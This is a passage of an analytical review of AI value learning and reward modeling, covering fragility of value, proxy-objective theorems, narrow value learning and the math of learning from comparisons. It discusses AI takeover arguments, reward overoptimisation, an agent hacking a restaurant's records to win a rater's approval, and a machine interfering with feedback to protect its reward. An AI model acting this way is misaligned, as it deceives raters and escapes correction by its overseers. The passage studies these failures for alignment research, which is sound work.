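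Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent machine would not see endless repetition as worthless, because it judges its actions by the values it has, and nothing in those values counts against repetition. He also rejects the argument that boredom must be useful because it evolved, and that any successful mind would therefore have it. An efficient agent has a reason to try new things while it is unsure which is best, but only until further trying is likely to lose more than it gains, whereas people keep wanting some novelty for its own sake. To readers who would happily leave the future to minds unlike ours, he replies that he would welcome strange civilisations too, but that the wish for variety is itself a human value, which a machine that values only paperclips doesn't share.

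### Complexity and fragility

Yudkowsky combined this with a claim about complexity. According to *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, any simple goal that someone proposes to program into an AI is almost certainly wrong. This goes beyond the observation that an intelligent machine may have bad goals. Even if that is true, a good machine might be easy to build if good goals took only slightly more code than a goal like making diamonds. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky restricts the claim to a machine that can't take in more data from people once its makers have finished it.

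He therefore proposed learning the values. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) he argued that the problem is solvable, though not simply, and recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values". Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to that learning, which needs an assumption that observing behaviour cannot supply.

Complexity doesn't imply fragility. A face is complicated, but a portrait with slightly wrong cheekbones is still recognisably a face. The case for fragility rests mostly on judgements about particular futures, and not everybody shares them. One commenter on the 2009 essay did not accept the boredom example. Someone who thinks good experiences add up, so that the millionth counts as much as the first, would call a universe filled with copies of one excellent experience extremely good. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows more easily if values multiply,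 so that a single zero makes the whole product zero.

### A formal version

A similar conclusion is possible even when values simply add up. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L numbers called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. The person's utility U and a cost C both rise whenever any attribute rises. Only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, so resources spent on one attribute are not available for the others. Each attribute i also has a lowest possible level, bᵢ.

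The designer gives the machine an objective, called the proxy, that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The machine moves the world gradually from one possible state to another. In the long run it raises the proxy to its maximum, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the machine works, so their conclusions hold for any algorithm that behaves this way.

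If the world settles down in some final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest level there. Otherwise the machine could take a little more from that attribute and use it to raise one that the proxy mentions. This may be harmless, because the lowest level may be tolerable. For a guarantee of disaster, the model needs two conditions:

- For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
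- At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

Under these conditions, a machine pursuing any incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, provided that the floor is low enough for that level. The compactness condition is also necessary, because if it fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy that a machine could pursue to the limit while the person's utility kept returning to some fixed level.

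### Maria's meals and savings

Suppose a machine manages Maria's food and pays for it from her savings. Let m be the standard of her meals and s the level of her savings, where a negative s means debt. Each is worth 1 − 2⁻ˣ to her at level x, so an increase is worth much more at a low level than at a high one. She can have any combination in which m + s is at most 2. She starts with poor meals and healthy savings, and the programmers have told the machine only to improve her meals.

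| Meals (m) | Savings (s) | Worth of meals | Worth of savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | −1 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.875 | −1 | −0.125 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.969 | −7 | −6.031 |
| 9 | −7 | 0.998 | −127 | −126.002 |

At first the machine helps her a lot, and her total is the highest possible at m = 1. By m = 3 the whole gain is gone. Between the last two rows, the machine improves her meals by 0.03 and reduces her savings by 120, because its objective counts only the meals.

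The proof finds the best meals possible while Maria's total stays at or above a chosen level. For a level of 0, the maximum is about 2.9, and compactness guarantees that it exists. From that point the machine can still improve the meals by taking a little more out of her savings, so the proxy's highest value lies outside the set of acceptable states, and a machine heading for it has to leave that set. The same reasoning works for a level of −10 or −1,000.

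Both conditions matter in this example. If nobody will lend to Maria, her savings can't go below 0, and the machine stops at m = 2 with a total of 0.75. She is better off than when she started, even though the objective left out something she cares about. If she can borrow up to 1, she ends up exactly as well off as when she started. If an extra unit of meals or savings were always worth the same to her, the compactness condition would fail, and trading one for the other would never hurt her.

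Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommendation system as their example. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, and the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for the other two, a total of 16. It may pass through 5 for each attribute, a total of 20, but it will end with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the rest, a total of about 14.1. The service is worse, but this is not a catastrophe. The unlimited losses in the theorem come from attributes that can keep falling, so the model supports a claim of disaster only where a machine can keep reducing something that people cannot do without.

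### How small an error has to be

The fragility of values gives a reason to think that wrongly inferred values would do great harm in a powerful machine, which the no-free-lunch theorem does not. Together they are the main case against *ambitious value learning*, the plan to learn everything a person or humanity values well enough to give to a powerful optimiser as its goal.

The two do not fit together perfectly, however, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study errors in which the objective omits an attribute entirely, while a learner might include everything but get the weights wrong. Suppose the machine values Maria's savings at half of what they are worth to her. It then settles at m = 1.5 and s = 0.5, and her total is 0.94 instead of the best possible 1. If it values them at an eighth, her total is 0.41, which is still better than at the start. At a hundredth, her total is about −3,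 and her losses are unlimited only when the weight is zero.

A machine that learned from Maria's behaviour could make either kind of mistake. If she sometimes orders the cheaper dish, the machine will give her savings some weight. If she is always too tired at seven o'clock to think about money, and the machine assumes that she knows what she is doing, it may give her savings none.

A small error in values is never enough for disaster if it is small for every possible outcome. If the inferred reward differs from the true one by at most ε for every outcome, the policy that is best by the inferred reward is worse than the truly best policy by at most 2ε per step, however powerful the optimiser is. This is because the inferred reward overestimates the chosen policy by at most ε per step and underestimates the truly best policy by at most ε per step.

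So the argument depends on errors that are small in familiar situations and large in unfamiliar ones. Leaving out Maria's savings causes an error of less than 1 as long as she is out of debt, but an error of 127 when s is −7. Tests on ordinary evenings would show little wrong with the objective, and a strong optimiser would take her to a situation where nobody had tested it. Researchers have measured this kind of loss in trained reward models and call it overoptimisation.

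### Exactly how fragile?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, wrote that she was not convinced that values are fragile enough to make the problem "world-destroyingly hard". She noted that in the usual illustrations, somebody tries to write down what is valuable and leaves out a whole item, such as boredom or consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system that has learned what faces look like also gets them slightly wrong, but the results still look like faces to her. She denies that a learned set of values would have the kind of error the argument requires, and the example with wrong weights supports her view.

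The best answer to Grace is that producing a typical face is a different task from producing the image that scores highest as a face. A generator that produces typical examples stays close to its training data. When researchers adjusted an image to activate a network's neurons as strongly as possible, they got noise and meaningless fine patterns. Maximising an estimate of value is closer to what these researchers did, so Grace's comparison is reassuring about systems that imitate but much less so about systems that search hard for a high score. A participant in the same discussion added that nobody knows how to measure the distance between two descriptions of value. Two descriptions that look nearly the same to a person may be far apart in the machine's representation. Others replied that machine learning is good at learning such measures. Whether language models have now learned this one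 is still disputed.

Grace also objected that the argument assumes an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI gains influence gradually and people can keep modifying it, the outcome depends on how fast they correct it compared with how fast its influence grows. She pointed out that the world is already full of agents with somewhat wrong values, such as corporations, and that laws and social pressure keep them more or less in check. Even if an AI's values did become permanent, she thought, the result might be a utopia that fell short of the best one. One reply was that institutions can now contain bad actors largely because no actor is much stronger than the rest, and that this would change if an AI became more powerful than most others combined, even if this happened gradually.

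A later review of the exchange argued that both sides had left out how goals get turned into outcomes. Fragility measures how much an outcome changes when the goals of whoever is in charge change, so it can't be determined until that process is specified. The same flawed objective might be ruinous for a machine that always takes the highest-scoring action and fairly safe for a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from among the better-scoring ordinary actions. This is a sound criticism of the slogan, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's original claim, which concerns any goal system that steers the future, whatever the AI's design.

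### Correcting the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies within their model. One is to keep the machine from changing any unmentioned attribute, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In Maria's case, though, a machine that can't touch her savings can't improve her meals either. Designers would also have to protect many attributes they don't know how to list.

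The other remedy is to let the person change the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the machine off. This isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the machine might give up a huge amount of savings for a tiny improvement in meals before the first check, and the only way to rule that out is to switch it off at once. The proof therefore assumes that the machine wastes nothing. It shows that the person gains if the proxy contains the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of cost, as long as the person revises it before the world has moved too far. At the start, a little more spent on meals is worth sixteen times as much to Maria as the same amount kept in savings. At m = 1 they are worth the same, and if she stops the machine there she gets the best possible result. With more attributes, combining this remedy with the other one leads to the best possible state.

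If people can keep revising the machine's objective, disaster is avoidable even when no single objective is ever complete, but the conditions are demanding. The machine must not change the world faster than people can respond, and it must not stop them from changing its objective. The person must also know which attributes matter most to her at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to later work, but Maria may revise the proxy at seven o'clock, when she is tired and wants a takeaway. Her wants must then still be separated from her mistakes, though the problem is milder because she no longer has to describe everything she values at once.

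### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky restated his case with Nate Soares in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about AI risk, lays out the book's core argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* On this argument, current methods produce AIs with a mix of strange drives that happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training. Such an AI would most want a world that people would find basically worthless. A superintelligent AI could take over the world, and would then optimise hard for what it wants.

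In this version, the wrong values come from training itself, not from someone forgetting an item in a list. Grace's observation that machines learn human concepts well therefore doesn't settle the matter, because an AI may understand perfectly what people value and still have different drives. The argument still relies on the fragility of value to claim that the AI's favourite world would be worthless, since a motive that led to good behaviour in training need not lead to anything good when taken to the extreme.

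Carlsmith's essay criticises this argument. He favours a plan in which people control the motivations and options of AI systems well enough to use their labour, especially for making the next generation of AIs safe. The plan would require an AI that doesn't seize power to bring about the world it most wants, even if that world is a bad one. It therefore challenges the step from what an AI most wants to what it will do and be able to get. Whether restraining an AI in this way is easier than getting its values right depends on how reliably an AI with strange drives would keep to limits when it had a real chance to break them. Under Carlsmith's plan, that restraint has to hold again with each more capable generation.

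A reader of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay pointed out that human moralities differ, so a future that preserved human morals might still horrify some people, though less than a galaxy of paperclips would. If every small difference in values were ruinous, nobody could trust another person's values with the future. Few people believe this about those whose values they broadly share, so the ruinous differences are probably a smaller class. This fits Yudkowsky's own statement that only some losses would destroy everything.

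One can also accept that good futures are rare but deny that they are unlikely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the view that, without serious and coordinated effort, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. But very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, and there are still plenty of aeroplanes because designers set out to make them. This argument rejects only the inference that a small target will probably be missed, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that somebody has to steer. The comparison is weakest on feedback. Aircraft designers could see whether a machine flew and try again after a crash. People aiming at a good future need a way to tell that they are approaching it, and they may get only one attempt.

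## The case that reward models do not need to recover a person's values

A machine that picks Maria's dinner can do the job well without knowing what she values in life, and it gets another attempt every evening. In 2015, Christiano distinguished two aims that people had both described as getting a machine to learn what someone wants. Ambitious value learning tries to capture everything a person cares about. *Narrow value learning* tries to capture only what someone wants within a limited task, including the smaller goals they pursue on the way, and people can correct the machine as it works. Christiano thought researchers worried about AI safety mostly had the ambitious aim in mind, and those with practical interests mostly had the narrow one.

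Under the ambitious aim, a machine must answer questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. It must also extend those answers to unfamiliar situations, including which kinds of creature deserve concern. Christiano doubted that a single "what I want" exists in many of these cases. A narrow learner can leave such questions open. Where Maria's preferences conflict, it only has to do as well as a human helper would and make changes that she would reliably recognise as improvements.

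Christiano himself raised the main worry about the narrow approach. A sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than people can, and its users will want it to carry them out, which goes far beyond fixing obvious slips. He replied that some goals are useful for almost anything a person might turn out to value, such as staying in control of one's machines, gaining resources and understanding the world. A machine that learned these goals robustly could pursue them as cleverly as it can and let its users decide later how to use the resources. It could also help someone think a question through without knowing what answer they would reach. Christiano concluded that safety researchers had dismissed the narrow approach too quickly, though he admitted that nobody understood well how it related to controlling a superintelligent system.

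### From the impossibility result to a smaller aim

Rohin Shah based an argument on the distinction in *Value Learning*, a sequence of essays published on the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 and 2019. The first essays, including Christiano's on goal inference and Armstrong's on the impossibility result, cover ambitious value learning and the obstacles to it. Later essays discuss whether an advanced AI needs a utility function to maximise at all, and the last ones cover narrow value learning.

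The starting assumptions are generous. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah gives the learner unlimited computing power and lets it put a person into any simulated environment, with fake memories, to see what they do. He still announced in the comments that he would argue the aim was "difficult and probably not what we should be aiming for". *Future directions for ambitious value learning* sets out the reasoning:

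1. A machine that only matches human performance will probably lose out to unsafe machines that exceed it, because there is money in exceeding it.
2. To exceed it safely, a machine has to separate people's mistakes from their values, which the impossibility result rules out without further assumptions.
3. People are so complicated that any model of their mistakes that a programmer writes down will be wrong.

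Shah did not think this closed the question. He suggested that researchers could accept a somewhat wrong model of mistakes and hope the result is good enough, or learn the mistakes and the rewards together under a weaker assumption than noisy rationality. Shah had worked on learning biases himself, and in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2020) he gave the example of people who discount the future more steeply than rationality could justify. Researchers could also study how the brain makes decisions, or require that what people say and what they do mostly agree. Each proposal adds an assumption. Making the machine uncertain about the utility function does not remove the need for one, because once it has used all the evidence, it will maximise the average of the functions it still considers possible, which is itself a single function.

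One commenter suggested asking people how they want to live while they work out their values, and then learning their values only from lives of that kind. Shah answered that this also contains a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. He thought it was better than most such models, but it could still be wrong.

He therefore shifted attention to the smaller aim. *What is narrow value learning?* defines it as getting a machine to do what people want in some domain, without expecting it to cope with novel circumstances. Shah's definition concerns the machine's behaviour, so a system that merely copies its supervisor counts as the simplest example. Christiano's version excluded such a system because it concerned the goals a machine learns.

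The impossibility theorem matters much less for a system that imitates people. One of the degenerate explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is that Maria wants to do exactly what she does. This reward function is useless to a machine meant to improve on her choices, but a machine that maximised it would imitate her perfectly. Imitation cannot take a machine beyond its supervisor's level, so Shah proposes learning from the supervisor's preferences over behaviour, since she can often judge a performance that she could not give. Reward modeling depends on the same idea.

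### Leike's two assumptions

Leike and colleagues wanted a method that was good enough in practice. They pointed out that people have flown to the moon even though physicists have not unified gravity with the other forces. They counted Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem against inverse reinforcement learning, but noted that researchers can relax the assumption of full rationality to some extent.

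The theorem bears on their plan because the plan assumes that machines can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They support this assumption by noting that most people learn what others intend, and that machine learning has succeeded with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it had enough labelled examples. But the label "cat" is nearly always correct, whereas a rater's preference is only evidence of what she intends, and how good that evidence is depends on the human model.

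Leike and colleagues also give a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of all courses of events in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, one can define a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps as long as events so far belong to H. Any policy that is optimal for this function behaves as intended with probability 1. The function doesn't describe what the user values or where she goes wrong, and only tests whether behaviour is as intended. The proof therefore suggests that a reward model might not need to recover anybody's values. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that anyone can learn the test from a reasonable amount of feedback.

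They come closest to the problem of the human model when they discuss how people give feedback. They write that algorithms should learn to interpret feedback in the long run. But an algorithm that can't yet interpret feedback can't learn to do so from feedback, so they propose starting with established forms, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and building on those. This is a reasonable engineering plan, but it relies on a human model to interpret those first forms.

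Leike and colleagues' other assumption is that judging an outcome is often easier than producing the right behaviour. They support it with a problem from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it, but they argue that it holds if the user also asks for an explanation.

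Leike et al. propose *recursive reward modeling* for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. People train simpler assistants to help them evaluate the next agent. If an agent writes a fantasy novel, assistants could help the user judge it by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and following how the characters develop. Leike et al. leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one agent to the next. They also warn that if the evaluation omits some aspect of the novel, the agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the same danger for attributes that an objective omits.

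Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, observe that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems grow more capable. They propose modelling what the evaluator believes the system did, in order to interpret the feedback. Suppose a rater prefers a program because she wrongly believes that it passed its tests. Someone would have to know about her mistaken belief to infer from her choice that she wants working programs. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, investigated a related case, in which people's feedback reflects mistaken ideas of how the task itself works. The assumption that judging is easy had let developers treat a comparison as a plain statement of what the user wants, without the better human model they need when judging is hard.

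### Whose preferences

Leike and colleagues consider one agent and one user. They set aside the "preference payload", their term for the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to trade off different users' preferences, and when an agent should disobey. They claim that their approach is compatible with any ethical theory as long as people supply enough feedback.

The separation is a sensible way to divide the work, but it does not fully hold when developers fit one reward model to many people's comparisons. Suppose four raters each compare answers A and B twenty times. Three of them slightly prefer A and choose it eleven times each. The fourth dislikes A and chooses it once. Of the eighty choices, 34 favour A and 46 favour B, so a reward model fitted to all of them scores B higher, although three of the four raters prefer A. That may be fair, since the fourth rater feels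 more strongly, but the developers still decided how to weigh people against each other when they pooled the data.

### What comparisons identify

The mathematics of learning from comparisons is short. Let r(A) and r(B) be the rewards of two outputs. Christiano and colleagues assume that the probability of a person preferring A is

P = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

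Only the difference between the rewards appears in the second form. Solving for it gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B).

The quantity on the left is the *log-odds* of choosing A. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952. Elo ratings in chess follow the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting the network to maximize the probability it gives to the choices people made.

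If Maria chooses a takeaway over cooking on eleven evenings out of twenty, the log-odds are ln(11/9), or 0.20. At nineteen out of twenty, they are ln 19, or 2.94. The comparison formula gives the size of the gap between the two rewards, whereas Ng and Russell's condition for optimal behaviour gives only an inequality. The extra information comes from her errors. If she never made an error, she would choose the takeaway every time, whether it was slightly better or far better, and the data would put no upper limit on the difference.

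Differences in reward also add up. If takeaway beats cooking by 0.20 and cooking beats skipping dinner by 2.94, then takeaway must beat skipping dinner by 3.14, so Maria should choose takeaway over skipping dinner about 96 times in 100. Enough comparisons therefore determine the reward of every output, up to a harmless constant added to all of them. The scale of the rewards depends on how random we assume raters' choices are. If we assumed every rater was twice as consistent, the same choices would imply rewards half as large.

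Comparisons of clips can even reveal potential shaping, which doesn't change optimal behaviour. Within a short clip, the added and subtracted rewards don't cancel, so the total changes by an amount that depends on where the clip starts and ends. The totals of two clips that end in different places will usually change by different amounts, which changes the predicted choice between them.

All of this holds only if the human model is right, and the model assumes that no rater perversely prefers worse outputs. Researchers can partly test the formula by checking whether the differences add up. But if an output's length or tone always adds a fixed amount to its appeal, the differences still add up, and that amount becomes part of the learned reward. For this reason, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that models of noisy but unbiased people are too simple.

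Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. That was their whole account of human error beyond the formula's own randomness. Half of the random answers happen to pick A, so the probability of seeing A chosen becomes 0.05 + 0.9P. The change looks minor, but it alters the inferred rewards:

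| Times A wins out of 20 | Reward difference, original formula | Reward difference with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 19 | 2.94 | no finite value |

If the model assumes that some answers are random, it predicts that people choose A at most 95 per cent of the time on average, so an observed rate of 95 per cent fits best with an unlimited gap in reward between A and B. The models with and without random answers agree that A is better. That is all a developer needs to choose between A and B, so defenders of reward modeling can fairly say that the exact size of the gap doesn't matter for that choice. It does matter when an agent has to weigh a small chance of a very bad result against a large chance of a slightly better one.

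### What the 2017 experiments showed

Christiano and colleagues first used this simple human model to train agents on tasks that already had a score. They hid the score from the agents and used it only to check the results. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but they never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

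The learned reward was sometimes more useful than the true one. In the driving game Enduro, agents struggle to learn to overtake other cars through random exploration. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained outperformed one trained on the game's own score. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their feedback worked better than artificial comparisons computed from the true score. These cases support the narrow view, because the reward model helped by differing from the true reward. However, the developers knew what success was in each task and could see that the agent had achieved it.

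The team then taught behaviours that had no existing score, and gave the feedback themselves. The backflip took 900 comparisons. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The team estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 of human time at the US minimum wage, and that an Atari experiment cost about $25 of computing. At that price there was little practical reason to wait for a better theory of human error.

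### Whether correction can replace an accurate human model

In the same experiments, agents did poorly when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, which left no way to correct the reward model later. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured part of the goal, and the agent had moved on to situations that the early comparisons did not cover. Leike and colleagues present a similar result from another Atari experiment, in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score collapsed.

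Feedback during training corrects this kind of error. The reward model then only has to be accurate for behaviour close to the agent's current behaviour, and people supply new judgements as the agent changes. This is the best evidence for the narrow view, since a flawed reward function worked well because it was used only briefly.

But correction comes after the behaviour, and some mistakes are too harmful to make even once. Leike and colleagues mention emails that a personal assistant should never write, and a cooking robot that might use poisonous ingredients. They suggest asking people in advance about hypothetical situations. This works only if the reward model is accurate in situations the agent has never visited, and the narrow approach was attractive partly because it did not seem to require this.

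Correction also moves the reward model towards the rater's judgement, so it cannot fix flaws in that judgement. If Maria approves a takeaway every evening but regrets it when she rates the meal again the next morning, her two sets of ratings disagree. Deciding which set counts takes a normative assumption.

The point came up soon after the plan was published. In a comment on Vika's (2018) announcement on the forum LessWrong, *New safety research agenda*, Wei Dai asked whether it was safe to assume that the user's judgement is sound. He argued that people are reliable only in a narrow range of situations, and that a very intelligent AI might change its user's surroundings until she was far outside that range. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was outside the paper's scope. He preferred to concentrate on aligning one agent with one user, which he considered the hardest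 technical part. Dai replied that the two problems could not be separated. He imagined a user who was herself an AI and had sensible preferences only about familiar situations. An agent that took her random preferences about unfamiliar situations seriously would count as aligned by a naive definition, but most people, he said, would find that unacceptable.

Dai's objection is a sound criticism of the definition, but it does little to undermine reward modeling as developers used it in 2017, when agents could not alter the rater's surroundings or interfere with the feedback. A more capable machine that maximised its current reward estimate would have a reason to interfere, because acting on a revised reward function would make it score lower on the current one. The narrow approach therefore avoids the need for a correct reward function only while people can still change the one they have.

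### How far "narrow" can stretch

Shah treats narrowness as a matter of degree. An algorithm that learns what food someone likes is very specific, and one that works out their life goals and helps achieve them is very general. He writes that a system that behaves well on all possible inputs resembles ambitious value learning. On this scale a general assistant is far from narrow, because users can ask it about anything.

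A task's ambition depends on more than its range of topics, though. If Maria asks an assistant whether to leave her job, it can describe the considerations and let her decide. A rater can judge whether the answer is clear and accurate without knowing what would be good for Maria, although choosing which considerations to mention depends on somebody's view of what matters. If the assistant manages her money, time and health for a year, it has to make trade-offs between them thousands of times between her checks. The second job requires much more knowledge of her values, even though it covers fewer topics. A general assistant can therefore stay fairly close to the narrow aim while people read each answer and act on it themselves, but it moves towards the ambitious aim as it acts for longer without review.

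Dai pressed Shah on longer periods. People want dollars because dollars buy things, so a machine that had learned only that its user wants dollars might keep collecting them after a devaluation. Shah conceded that the machine would not notice by default. He expected people's priorities to shift gradually, so that the machine would need new feedback eventually but not immediately, and he thought it could learn when to ask. That is plausible for ordinary changes but less plausible for changes that the machine itself brings about quickly.

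Dai also doubted that a machine could judge the worth of different resources in a new situation without a rough idea of what they were ultimately for. He argued that people guess each other's immediate wants well largely because they already know what others ultimately care about. Shah accepted much of this. He expected a capable system to know that people don't want to die and prefer happiness to suffering, and to use this knowledge when inferring what someone wanted in a particular task, but not to turn it into a function to maximise. On that account, a reward model for a broad assistant does need some information about people's deeper values, but that information can be incomplete and partly wrong, provided that the machine uses it to interpret requests and asks when it is unsure.

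## The case that reward modeling contains the same problem

The narrow approach relies on people who judge what a machine does, and critics of reward modeling point out that judging is also behaviour. When a rater reads two answers and clicks on one, the click is an action in a situation, and the rater's clicks for every possible pair of answers are part of their policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds for any policy, so these clicks are compatible with any reward function for the answers, as are star ratings and written comments.

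*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the point using Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". A ranking records only which output a person clicked on in a particular context, not what a system ought to do.

### One formula for every kind of feedback

The clearest statement that feedback is behaviour comes from researchers who wanted to make better use of it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost everything a person does around a robot as a choice that reveals what they want. Their recipe needs the set C of options the person was choosing from, which may be implicit, and a *grounding function* ψ, which translates each option into something the robot could do. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

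P(c) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in C, r is the reward function and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. This is Boltzmann rationality. With two outputs to choose from, and β set to 1, it becomes the comparison formula that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017.

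Suppose Maria has a robot that cooks for her:

| What Maria does | Options she was choosing from | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two menus | The two menus | The menu she picked is probably better |
| Cooks a dish while the robot watches | Every way she could have cooked | Her way is close to the best |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping was better than what it was about to do |
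| Tells it to keep off the rug | Every instruction she might have given | Routes that avoid the rug are better on average |
| Leaves her shoes lined up in the hall | Every state the hall could be in | She likes the shoes lined up |

Because all the evidence has the same form, the robot can combine it by multiplying the probabilities. Jeon and colleagues also let the robot choose which kind of feedback to ask for next. In their experiments, demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning.

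Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations because the person sees both options, so nobody has to guess what they were choosing from. With a demonstration, the robot may guess wrongly, for instance by assuming that Maria considered a recipe she has never heard of. But a comparison still doesn't show how the person gets from what they want to what they choose, which is what the theorem is about.

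Critics can therefore use the unified formula to show that a developer who switches from demonstrations to comparisons, or adds ratings and instructions, keeps the same human model. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, given the reward function. If Maria is tired whenever she cooks, picks menus or gives orders, combining her feedback makes the robot more confident without making it more accurate. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that a robot with a wrong human model might infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

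### Why Boltzmann rationality is a normative assumption

Boltzmann rationality avoids the impossibility theorem by fixing the planner in advance. It is partly an empirical claim. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that noisy rationality explains people's behaviour better in several data sets, but add that it fails when people repeat the same mistake, because the learner takes the repetition as a sign of what they want.

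Choice data can't test another part of the assumption, the sign of β. In the formula, β and r appear only as a product, so changing the sign of both leaves every prediction the same. A negative β describes someone like the perverse Maria, who picks the drink she hates. Researchers sensibly take β to be positive, but they could not have learned this from any number of clicks. They are relying on a premise about values, that people usually choose what is better for them.

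Few people would dispute that premise as a rough generalisation, but the formula applies it to every regularity in people's choices, including their habitual mistakes.

### A worked example: flattery

Suppose a rater wants only good answers but unknowingly favors flattering ones. Each unit of flattery sways them as much as half a unit of quality.

| Answer | Quality | Flattery | Pull on the rater (quality + 0.5 × flattery) |
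|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

Answer A is better by 1. If the rater ignored flattery and followed the Boltzmann formula, they would choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Instead they respond to the last column, where B leads by 0.5, and choose B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62 per cent. A developer who fits a reward model to these choices gets log-odds of 0.5 in favour of B and infers values of 2.5 for B and 2 for A (up to a constant).

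Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct the estimate. With 100 comparisons of A and B, the estimated gap is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.2. With 10,000, the standard error falls to about 0.02, but the estimate is still 0.5, which has the wrong sign because the true gap in quality is −1.

Comparing other answers doesn't help either. Take an answer C with quality 3 and no flattery. The rater prefers C to B by 0.5, B to A by 0.5, and C to A by 1, so the differences add up exactly as the formula predicts. The rater behaves just like someone who thinks compliments make an answer better, and whose true reward function is quality plus half of flattery. For that second person, the reward model is right. The two people would click identically on every possible pair of answers, so the comparisons can't show which of them is the rater.

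Training a system on this reward model makes the error larger. Suppose the system can trade one unit of quality for three units of flattery, which is the difference between A and B. Each trade raises the learned reward by 0.5. Five trades from A produce an answer with quality −3, flattery 15 and a learned reward of 4.5, the highest in the example so far.

A developer who has decided that flattery shouldn't count can tell raters to ignore it, or measure it and subtract its effect. That decision is a normative assumption, but an easy one to make because almost everyone agrees with it. The example shows that somebody has to supply the correction from outside the comparisons, not that reward modeling is hopeless. Supplying a correction is hard for influences on raters that nobody has thought to list.

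Other mistakes come from what raters believe. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes asking a system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the restaurant's records and puts her name on someone else's reservation. She sees that she has a table and gives the system a thumbs up. Her feedback rewards the wrong behaviour because she doesn't know how the system got the table, even though what she wants is clear.

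*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) concerns raters' beliefs about what the system will be able to do after training. A rater may prefer the shorter of two routes because it is best for an agent that acts optimally afterwards. If the trained agent turns out to be less capable, preferring the longer route would have been better. A study with human participants confirmed that these beliefs affect preferences. The paper also addresses what a rational rater should believe about the agent's capabilities, which people's choices don't determine.

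### Which problems developers can fix

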